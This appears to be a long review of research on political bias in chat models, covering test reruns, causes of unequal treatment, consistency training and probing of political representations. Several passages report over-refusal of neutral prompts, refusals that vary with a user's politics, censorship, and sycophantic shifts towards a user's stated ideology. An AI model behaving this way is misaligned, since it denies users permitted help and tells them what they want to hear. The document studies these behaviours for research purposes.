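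| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

With the *Post*'s full instructions, the rerun gave a similar figure for GPT-5.5 and 38.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have mattered more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. A possible reason is that the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side.

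Other models show the same sensitivity. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's apparent position on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of statements to agree or disagree with. It calls a single pass through the questionnaire unreliable.

However, the rerun doesn't show that the models are neutral. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that a model could mention both sides every time and still always choose the left-wing policy. Under stricter scoring that checked for this, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21.1 per cent failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. Of Opus 4.8's answers, 29.5 per cent showed a leftward preference, and all of those gave the other side serious consideration. So the *Post* exaggerated how often these models leave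 out one side in ordinary use, but it was right about the direction of their lean.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored the rerun. They come from the same two companies as the models under test, but this is less of a concern because GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the 180 labels the *Post* assigned. The post's author also judged 30 cases before seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts and agreed with all 30.

### Developers marking their own work

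Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive, objected in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* that the model companies are "essentially grading their own homework". They choose the questions, define bias, supply the grader and decide what to publish. Hall argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that until better measures exist, technology executives effectively decide the ideological direction of their models.

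If Anthropic's grader favoured Claude, its ranking should differ from those of outside judges. The table compares three tests by developer.

| Developer | Even-handed pairs, Anthropic | Left-only answers, *Post* | Left to right failures, Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 5 to 1 |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 13 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 16 to 1 |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 1 to 4 |

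Google ranks ahead of Anthropic, and Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, in all three tests. The American readers in 2025 also rated Google's models least slanted and OpenAI's most. This is only weak evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did not skew the ranking in Anthropic's favour, because the tests cover different versions of the models and Forum AI's ratios do not measure how often a chatbot fails. The results for Grok are less consistent. It scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's pairs, but Forum AI found that its failures mostly leaned right, and the readers had placed xAI's models second for left-leaning slant. A model can treat opposed requests alike and still state firm opinions when a question is neutral.

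The ranking is weaker evidence of how even-handed the models are in absolute terms. A grader that is too lenient with every model would produce the same order with higher scores, and a reader who saw only Anthropic's table might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

Anthropic answers the charge of self-marking by saying that anyone can repeat the test. It has published the prompts and the grader's instructions, and says it is working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how Claude handles free expression. Harris and colleagues have already used the method to evaluate the models they trained, and based their training pairs on the test's categories and kinds of task. OpenAI's announcement contains sample prompts and a shortened version of its grader's instructions, so an outsider could build a similar test but not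 repeat the original.

Rerunning a test can expose a biased grader or a lucky result, but it can't settle whether equal treatment was the right thing to measure, because the rerun uses the same definition and prompt pairs. Outside audits don't have to reuse that definition, but they are harder to rerun. Forum AI chose its own definition and experts, but it grades with its own proprietary AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the data when it responded to the findings.

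## Why a model treats similar topics unequally

A test with paired prompts can show that a model treats two sides differently, but not why. For example, an early version of ChatGPT said good things about Black people when a user asked it to, but declined to do the same for white people. When the user asked about both groups in one conversation, ChatGPT complimented both if the user asked about Black people first and refused both if the user asked about white people first. The user repeated the conversations several times with the same basic result. Questions about Asian people gave less consistent answers, which the user attributed to the lack of a standard script for them.

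The order of the questions explains why the second answer matched the first, but not why ChatGPT's opening answer depended on which group it was asked about. Perhaps, in the text that models learn from, requests to praise white people as a race often come from white supremacists, and ChatGPT had learned to avoid anything similar. This is only a guess, because a conversation cannot show what was in the training data.

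Researchers can test a possible cause by changing it and keeping everything else the same. If a model answers a question in one language and refuses to answer it in another, the language made a difference. But the experiment doesn't show what in the model's training made it sensitive to language. Researchers have decent evidence that most of the proposed causes matter, but much less evidence about how training produced their effects.

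### The words of the request

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond similarly to the same prompts in English and Swahili. They took 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A [group] is known for...", and filled the gap with descriptions of people by race, religion, age and six other characteristics. This gave 4,900 English prompts, which they machine-translated into Swahili. They asked the models to finish each sentence in a few words.

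GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of GPT-5.2's refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper reports a "refusal rate" of 17.8 per cent for "Black person", but this seems to be that description's share of all refusals, since 30 out of 169 is 17.8 per cent. If each description appeared once with each of the 50 sentences, GPT-5.2 refused about 60 per cent of the English prompts about a Black person.

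The researchers call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral. A cautious person might still hesitate to complete "A Black person tends to...", since almost any ending would generalise about race, but the same concern would apply in Swahili, where GPT-5.2 completed every sentence. Stereotypes appeared in 51.2 per cent of its Swahili answers about race and 39.2 per cent of its English ones. Refusals may account for much of that gap. The paper's statistics imply 600 race prompts in each language. If the grader counted the 104 English refusals as free of stereotypes, then about 47 per cent of the remaining English answers contained them.

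The experiment shows that language affects whether GPT-5.2 refuses. Native speakers found mistakes in the translations, including a wrong word for "Sikh", but such mistakes could hardly have kept the model from recognizing every group. Zhang and colleagues infer that training tied the refusals to English words instead of to the meaning of the request, but acknowledge that they cannot observe the mechanism. They also found that in a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, the internal predictions for the two languages grew further apart through most of the layers. This fits the idea that a model handles the two languages separately, but Qwen is much smaller than GPT-5.2, the model that refused.

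GPT-5.2 might be reacting to particular words, or it might have learned to refuse whenever such a topic comes up in English. Researchers could test which explanation is right by describing the same groups in unusual English terms. If the refusals disappeared, that would mean particular words had triggered them.

Wording also matters within English. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote matched versions of each question using the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". All ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The change of words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download,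 and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models.

On a five-point scale, the average shift ranged from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for the war in Gaza. Some of this may reflect real differences in meaning, because "illegal" implies a claim that "undocumented" does not. For the open-weight models' written answers, the share of reversals was 7.8 per cent with one grader model and 20.5 per cent with another.

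### The order of the conversation

A chat model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If it has already complimented one race, or refused to, it is likely to do the same when asked about another. This would explain why ChatGPT's second answer matched its first.

The ChatGPT conversations amount to a small experiment, since the user asked the same two questions and changed only their order. But one person ran it informally, on a model OpenAI has long since replaced. Larger studies can't confirm the result because they mostly test single questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

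ChatGPT treated the two groups differently in separate conversations but alike when both requests were in the same conversation. Whether it then complimented both groups or neither depended on which group the user mentioned first, so consistency alone does not determine which treatment is right.

### Who seems to be asking

Models also respond to what users reveal about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from three political questionnaires. Some versions of the questions began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 500 Pew survey questions that divide the parties most, they checked whether each answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. The ranges in the table run from the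 lowest model to the highest.

| What the user said | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the user as a university researcher who studies AI changed each model's figure by at most five points, so the models were not simply reacting to the presence of an introduction.

The study's main measure is how far a model's answers are from each party's. By that measure, models shifted eight times as much for a conservative as for a progressive. The ratio is smaller in percentages, with falls of 28 to 62 points for a conservative and rises of 10 to 17 for a progressive. Part of the imbalance arises because models that already side with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left.

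Only the opening sentence changed, so the experiment shows that it affected the answers. It is less clear that the models were trying to please the user, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as an instruction to answer in character. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. That is weak support, because with only six models the correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would also appear if every model imitated much the same conservative, since those that started further left would have further to move.

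Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that part of the models' usual left lean comes from adapting to an imagined researcher. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 per cent of replies. Asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75 per cent of the time when the user had said nothing, 87 per cent when the user was a progressive and 19 per cent when the user was a conservative. But a model might give its own answer and then attribute it to the asker.

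Another of their checks fits the suggestion poorly. Introducing the asker as a student, an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers by at most 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have changed the answers more. There is therefore good evidence that stating the asker's identity affects the answers, but it is an inference that an imagined identity does too.

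Macmillan-Scott and colleagues avoided the ambiguous instruction by giving models a short biography of the user. They created 2,700 profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, and asked questions based on national election surveys after each one. All eight models that gave enough usable answers shifted their answers towards the user's stated ideology. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, on a five-point scale. The other four characteristics had much smaller effects.

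The biographies also affected whether some models answered at all. The table shows how often three of them refused on the first attempt.

| Model | Liberal user | Neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |

All three models refused conservatives most often, but their refusals otherwise followed different patterns. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused more whenever the user had a stated ideology, while Llama 3.1 8B refused liberals least. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4 per cent of the time, and no characteristic changed its refusal rate by as much as five percentage points.

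Because the questions were identical, the biographies must have caused these differences. The models could have learned to respond this way from an unbalanced group of raters or from their pretraining text, but the source is unknown. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that finding it would require comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training.

### How plausible the request seems

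Two requests that look alike may differ in ways that affect the answer. *Poli-Bias* uses pairs of scenarios that swap the attacker and the victim in an invented conflict, set in the future so that it won't match real events. Some models still rejected one version as factually wrong but accepted the other. For example, a model might analyse a Russian attack on Ukraine but object that Ukraine has not attacked Russia.

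Most of these objections came from two models by the Chinese company Alibaba. In pairs of countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries 22.3 per cent of the time, and Qwen3.5-397B did so 14.2 per cent of the time. No other model exceeded 2.8 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B's average bias score for these pairs was 4.96 out of 15. Leaving out pairs with refusals lowered the score to 3.56, and leaving out pairs with rejected scenarios lowered it to 3.27, not far above its 2.85 on the control pairs.

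The researchers also tested plausibility directly. Telling the models to accept the scenarios as hypothetical lowered the bias scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7. Some models' scores rose when the researchers moved the scenarios to an earlier year, where they could clash with known events. This is good evidence that plausibility helps cause unequal treatment, at least in those models.

The likelihood of an attack doesn't affect its legal classification, so it isn't a good reason for unequal treatment here. It would be if the user had asked whether the attack took place.

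Plausibility does not explain other differences between countries. The seven models' average bias scores were highest for China and Taiwan (5.33) and for Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and lowest for Ethiopia and Eritrea (2.89). *Poli-Bias* offers two untested explanations. Well-known conflicts may appear more often in the training data, or developers may have added safeguards for them.

### Rules set by developers and states

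Developers sometimes intend the difference. For *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan's sovereignty and Tibetan independence, and used a language model to write counterparts about other countries. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B, an older Alibaba model, declined the prompt about China but answered the one about France.

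They define censorship as refusing because a subject is politically sensitive, rather than to protect people from harm. To separate the two, they check whether a model still refuses when the prompt only names the subject and makes no harmful request. By this standard, they find that most of the seven models they tested, which include American ones, censor to some degree.

The standard can show that a subject triggers refusals, but not who wanted them. Yadav and colleagues list several ways a developer can cause refusals, including filtering the training text, fine-tuning, restrictive instructions and a separate program that blocks certain requests. The Chinese example is what one would expect if the developer were following a government's rules, but that is an inference from the model's behaviour. The French counterpart may also have been less sensitive.

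*Poli-Bias* offers a more controlled comparison, because its scenarios differ only in the countries. The two Qwen3.5 models' bias scores were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on other pairs of countries in conflict or tension. The difference was at most 0.55 points for the other five models. One of those five, MiniMax-M2.7, is also Chinese, so a model's country of origin does not fully determine how it treats China.

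American developers' rules may also produce differences between topics. In the biography experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 per cent of the time on abortion, 4.5 per cent on Gaza and 2.5 per cent on Ukraine. Anthropic's published list of subjects on which Claude should not take a side includes abortion rights but neither war. The list could explain Claude's refusals, but not why Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna, which other companies developed, also refused most often on abortion. When the text of a developer's rule is public, outsiders can test its effect more directly by running the model with and without it.

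### Training for equal treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, ran such a test on Claude as part of a larger project to measure unequal treatment and train a model to avoid it. They study slant that a reader of only one answer would miss. For example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from the cover-up of abuse to authoritarian politics. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

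Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. It asks a model to argue that each is good, bad, right and wrong, in five different phrasings, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. GPT-5.5 grades the answers on two measures:

- **Sentiment consistency**: whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric. The grader looks for 38 techniques, such as using loaded words for one side or demanding stronger evidence from it.
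- **Helpfulness consistency**: whether each answer, taken alone, does what the user asked.

The helpfulness measure does not detect unequal help. A model would score 50 per cent whether it fully helped one side and refused the other or gave both sides partial help.

In the test of Anthropic's rule, adding the even-handedness instructions from Claude.ai to Claude Opus 4.7 raised the model's sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. This is experimental evidence that a developer's rule changes how evenly a model treats two sides.

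Phan and colleagues then tried to improve both measures at once by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. They started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model keep the issues that clearly divide left and right.

Half of the prompts ask for one side's case, in the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is". Gemini 3.1 Pro grades how helpful the answer is, and the reward runs from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

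The other half say "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini wrote two reference answers in advance, one subtly left-wing and one subtly right-wing. Gemini then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and judges whether it is helpful. The reward is the points for balance multiplied by the points for helpfulness.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
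|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| At the midpoint but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| At the midpoint but unusable | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An evasive answer therefore receives a third of the reward a helpful one does, however balanced it is. Phan and colleagues argue that rewarding only balance would teach the model to hedge, and that rewarding only helpfulness would teach it to adopt whatever slant the user asked for.

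Both rewards score each answer on its own, without comparing it to the answer to the opposing request. The two sides should get equal treatment because the same standard applies to both.

The table gives the results in percentages. The last column shows even-handedness on Anthropic's public set of paired prompts, which the training did not use.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness | Anthropic's pairs |
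|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

The trained model had an advantage in the first two columns, because one of the test's five phrasings was also used in training and the graders used the same list of techniques. The rise from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's differently worded prompts is better evidence. The choice of grader affected the scores more than the ranking. All four grader models tested gave the trained model the highest average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored its sentiment consistency at only 45.2 per cent.

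As a side effect, the training reduced refusals on Anthropic's pairs from 4 per cent to none, which is an improvement only if every request deserves an answer. It also shifted the model's own policy preferences, although it didn't target them. On a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump 9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

A more serious problem is that Gemini's answers determine what the model treats as the middle. If Gemini's left-wing answer on a topic is mild and its right-wing answer is extreme, the midpoint between them is right of centre, and training will pull the model towards it. The team checked the reference answers and found that 97.6 per cent of Gemini's pairs differed clearly enough to use, but this shows only that the two answers lean in opposite directions, not that they lean equally far. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any imbalance in the reference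 answers would carry over to the trained model, and that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

### Cause or symptom

Consistency training can succeed even if no one knows why the model treated similar topics unequally. It rewards the desired answers, and a strong enough reward could outweigh a habit learned from raters, pretraining or another model's examples, though the original cause might remain.

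One result suggests that the training changed more than the answers it rewarded. In a separate test, the model chose between outcomes affecting different groups of people, and the researchers calculated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. Before training, it valued white people more than every other racial group, by a factor of about 38 on average. After training, the factor was about 3, which is still far from equal. None of the training prompts required such choices. For public figures, the gap narrowed less, from a factor of about 35 to about 15.

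Even so, the old associations might remain after the training, as they probably did when Bhatia and colleagues retrained a model on abortion. A change of circumstances could then make them affect the model's answers again.

Researchers could check this by testing the trained model in conditions its training did not cover. They could state that the user is a conservative, translate the prompts into Swahili, or ask about the two sides in one conversation and then reverse the order. If the unequal treatment returned, the training had suppressed it only in the kind of conversation used in training. Phan and colleagues tested only single questions, mostly about American politics, and they note that a user's opinions may emerge over a longer conversation.

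Knowing the cause would often let a developer use a simpler remedy, such as deleting a sentence from a system prompt, adding examples in other languages, or telling the model to accept a hypothetical scenario. That last instruction reduced unequal treatment in three of the *Poli-Bias* models without further training.

### When equal treatment is a mistake

Some of the pairs in Phan and colleagues' test are not true counterparts. One pair asks the model to explain how good systemic racism is and how good rugged individualism is. Many people value rugged individualism, but systemic racism is the name of a wrong, and people who doubt that it exists don't defend it as good. A sensible model would answer the two requests differently, but a model that praised both equally would score better. Asking whether racism or individual effort does more to explain differences in income would give the two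 sides comparable claims to argue.

Training towards a midpoint is also a problem when one side has better evidence. The reward is highest halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, even if one is much closer to the facts. Yet the list of 38 techniques includes false balance (giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus). Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone, but their three additional tests don't show whether it does, because none measures factual accuracy.

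A model can also treat everyone equally badly. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score in *Poli-Bias* for countries in conflict or tension, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. ChatGPT treated Black and white people equally when it declined to compliment either. A developer who only wanted to close the gap could be satisfied with both results, though neither helps the user. But when the request is for a threatening letter, refusing both sides is the right way to treat them equally.

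In other cases, people disagree about whether two requests are alike. GPT-5.5's gentler treatment of Islam counts as bias in Phan and colleagues' test because they regard the two religions as counterparts. Someone could reply that Muslims are a small minority in the United States, and that a sweeping attack on their religion is more likely to encourage hostility towards them. Someone else could answer that a religion's size doesn't affect whether criticism of it is fair. A developer has to take a side before deciding whether GPT-5.5's answers need correcting.

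## Whether the judgement is understanding or learned association

GPT-5.2 refused to finish some sentences about race in English but none in Swahili, which is what one would expect of a model that had learned to be wary of certain words. Yet chat models can also give a competent account of both sides of the abortion debate, which a list of risky words could not produce. Whether either fact bears on understanding depends on what the word means, and philosophers don't agree on that. It is easier to ask what someone who understood controversy could do that someone with a memorised list of touchy subjects could not. At least four abilities would separate the two people, and each gives a test for a model:

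- Its judgement carries over to new topics, wordings and languages.
- It can say who disagrees and why, in terms that each side would accept.
- A representation of the disagreement inside the model drives its answer.
- It can foresee a dispute that has not happened yet.

A model could label famous disputes correctly by relying on keywords alone, so success at this task doesn't show understanding. A model that does understand controversy may still make mistakes, just as many people who understand politics well would not have predicted that millions of people would argue about the colours of a dress.

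### The argument from how models learn

One argument against understanding starts from training:

1. A model learned its judgement of what is controversial from correlations, in text and in raters' scores.
2. Learning from correlations alone does not produce understanding.
3. So the model does not understand what is controversial.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the first is close to true. A model can read a written rule in its system prompt, but its ability to apply the rule came from the same training as its other abilities.

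The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known defence of the second premise in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside them. Their argument seems stronger for a word like "hot" than for a public dispute, because people conduct disputes largely in words that end up in the training text. Still, the text leaves out many of the experiences that give people their convictions, such as having an abortion or growing up in a church. In a 2023 review of the wider debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that there may be more than one kind of understanding. If so, the second premise is too sweeping.

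Learning from correlations can also produce more than a list of associated words. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) discusses both the criticism that models statistically absorb patterns in their training text and evidence that their internal representation of political perspective is orderly. These are compatible, since the orderly representation could consist of the absorbed patterns.

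People also learn by association which topics are contentious. A child may learn that religion is a touchy subject because the adults go quiet whenever an uncle mentions it, even though nobody explains why. If the second premise were right, the many people whose knowledge began this way could not understand that religion divides people.

A defender of the argument can reply that people can revise such a lesson when they learn a reason to. Suppose the child later hears that the uncle fell out with his parents when he left their church. She can work out that the trouble was about him, and talk about religion freely with her friends. A bare association would not change when she heard the story, and would fade only after enough conversations in which nobody went quiet.

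This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from how the learner acquired the lesson to whether the learner can revise it. Researchers can test this in a model. They could ask about a subject on which the model normally hedges, such as a town's plan to add fluoride to its water, after giving it one of three passages: evidence that the plan's opponents have dropped their objections, unrelated facts about the town, or the user's bare assertion that the matter is settled. A model that revises its judgement for reasons should hedge much less after the evidence than after the other two. The bare assertion is an essential control because models' answers shift considerably when a user merely claims to be a conservative.

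*MillStone* comes close to this. It measures models' stances on disputed issues before showing them any arguments, as a baseline for judging how open they are to persuasion. In this baseline, every model that took the full test chose the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, and Llama 3.1 8B chose "pro" 78.8 per cent of the time. When a model answers "pro" after reading a "pro" argument, the argument may therefore have had little influence. The test also measures which side a model takes rather than whether it recognises that the issue is disputed.

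The revisions a model makes during a conversation do not carry over to the next one, because the conversation does not change its parameters. But this is a limit on its memory, and a person with severe amnesia can still follow an argument.

### The argument from unequal treatment

Another argument starts from how models behave:

1. Anyone who understood what makes a topic controversial would treat like cases alike.
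2. Models do not treat like cases alike.
3. So models do not understand what makes a topic controversial.

There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, reports that the models leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English. Neither result looks like a judgement about the dispute itself, which is the same in any language. Someone who asks in Arabic about a dispute between an Arab country and its neighbour has not asked for the Arab side of it, even if the models were treating the language as a clue to the audience and adapting to it.

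The weak point is the first premise, because a model that treats like cases differently may still recognise that they are alike. In late 2022 a user asked ChatGPT to answer in the voice of a well-known AI safety researcher. It explained why the things it was doing were wrong, and then did them. Similarly, a doctor can smoke while understanding what smoking does. Claude Sonnet 4 also often predicted that it would refuse a request and then complied.

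To survive this objection, the first premise would have to be that anyone who understood would *recognise* like cases as alike. Unequal answers in separate conversations are not enough to show that the model fails to do this. One could test it by putting the two requests side by side and asking the model whether they differ in any way that should matter.

The objection is also limited, because there would be little point in saying a model understood a dispute if what it could explain about the dispute never affected its answers. So it is worth finding out whether a model's internal information about disagreement influences what it writes.

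### Political perspective inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that best predict some fact about the text, then test the probe on new text. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and shifting the activations along that direction raises or lowers the probe's output.

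Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied this method to three small chat models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, beginning "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations before the model continued. They then trained probes to predict the politician's position, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each probe used the activations of one attention head, a small component that gathers information from earlier in the text. Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads.

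In all three models, the best probe's ranking of politicians it had not been trained on correlated with the real ranking at about 0.85. When the team shuffled the positions at random, the correlation was about 0.15. More flexible formulas did hardly any better, which supports the idea that the models store political position along a straight line.

A probe could do this well if the model had only memorised where each politician stands, so the team also tested the same probes, without retraining them, on statements attributed to 400 news outlets. The correlations with the outlets' published slant ratings were between 0.72 and 0.80, so the probes had picked up something more general than politicians' names.

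The team then pushed the activations along these directions while the models wrote about nine issues. Stronger pushes towards the conservative end produced more conservative text, according to ratings by GPT-4o, which closely matched those of ten human raters. The correlation between the strength of the push and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The method also worked on two subjects too recent for Llama 2's training data. These were an American law on nuclear energy and the 2023 car workers' strike, though strikes in general have long been politically divisive.

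These probes measure which side a text takes, not whether anyone disputes it. When Mistral wrote an essay on abortion, the reading moved towards the liberal end in the passage about a woman's right to decide and towards the conservative end in the passage about ending a human life. The average reading for an evenly balanced essay would be near the middle of the scale, and the reading for a pancake recipe might be there too. A mean rating has the same weakness. Hu, Yang and colleagues add in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can conflate distinct political concepts.

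Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come closer to separating disputed statements from undisputed ones in *Persona Perspectives*, although that was not their aim. They trained probes to recognise true statements and morally acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples, such as facts about films and lies told to an employer. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes.

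The role made little difference on uncontroversial examples, where accuracy stayed high for every probe except one, which fell from 97 to 88 per cent. It had a large effect on controversial examples. For actions that conservatives would be expected to approve of, on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent in the liberal role and between 67 and 97 per cent in the conservative role, depending on the probe.

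The change in reading between the two roles could therefore be a sign of controversy, since it would be small for the pancake recipe and large for a one-sided claim about abortion. But the readings differed because the researchers told the model to take each side in turn, and the experiment doesn't show that the model compares the two sides when an ordinary user asks about abortion. GPT-5-mini also chose which statements each side would endorse, and nobody checked its choices against the views of real partisans.

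The same experiment bears on whether a model can describe each side in terms that side would accept. In each role, the model's internal associations between words shifted in much the same way as they do in real partisan text, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of differences. The largest shift was towards a favourable view of the role's own side. In the liberal role, the model associated the same words with both "liberal" and "good", and in the conservative role it did the same with "conservative" and "good". The resemblance to partisan writing is encouraging, but a caricature could show it too. A direct test would mix the model's accounts of the conservative case on abortion with accounts by actual conservatives, and see whether conservative readers could pick out the model's.

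### Information that can be read and information that is used

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between decodable information and information that is used, in brains as well as models. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how a person will categorise the object. *Use and usability* (2026), on the concept of representation, makes the general point that a state can contain decodable information without affecting anything else in the system.

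In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research, with each speaker's expertise ranging from a school pupil's to a professor's. A probe identified the conversation partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, where it was 79 per cent accurate (guessing would give 25 per cent). When the researchers altered the activations at that layer to match a partner of a different level, a measurement at the last layer moved by only 1 per cent of the full difference. The same alteration at layer 36 moved it by 86 per cent, although by layer 40 the probe could barely identify the partner's level.

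Some of that rise is to be expected, because a change made shortly before the final measurement has few layers left to fade in. But the model's predictions showed the same contrast. Changes in late layers replaced about a third of its five most probable next words, while changes at layer 8 had almost no effect. The study covers one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

Removing information is a more direct way to find out whether a model relies on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried this with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to give false answers. They split the activations into thousands of features, then ranked these once by how heavily the probe weighted them and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16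 features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for 16 chosen at random.

A good detector can be a poor control. In an invented example, disputed topics score on average one point higher than undisputed ones on each of two internal measurements. Among topics of the same kind, the first measurement has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. If the two vary independently, the best detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1, so it relies mostly on the second measurement. But disputed and undisputed topics differ by the same amount on both measurements, so a change that turned one kind into the other would have to move both equally.

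*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions between these two extremes in three models, for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering the model was either the plain difference itself or closer to it than the best direction for detecting the concept.

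Work on partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B shows how hard it can be to establish what information a model uses. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) asked the chat version to name the party of members of Congress from single tweets, and it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. A probe on its activations separated the parties much better, and would sort about 83 per cent of tweets correctly if the scores for each party roughly follow a bell curve. Part of the gap arises because only the probe was trained on labelled tweets, but the model's activations do seem to contain more information about party than its answers show.

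Tam then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. Pushing one way made the model describe Medicare for All, a national health insurance plan, as fairer and more effective, and pushing the opposite way produced the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers". Removing the direction worked less reliably, and the text about the plan still sounded conservative. Pushing hard shows that a model can respond to a signal, while removing the signal shows how much the model ordinarily depends on it. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, likewise notes that it remains unclear how such representations contribute to a model's decisions.

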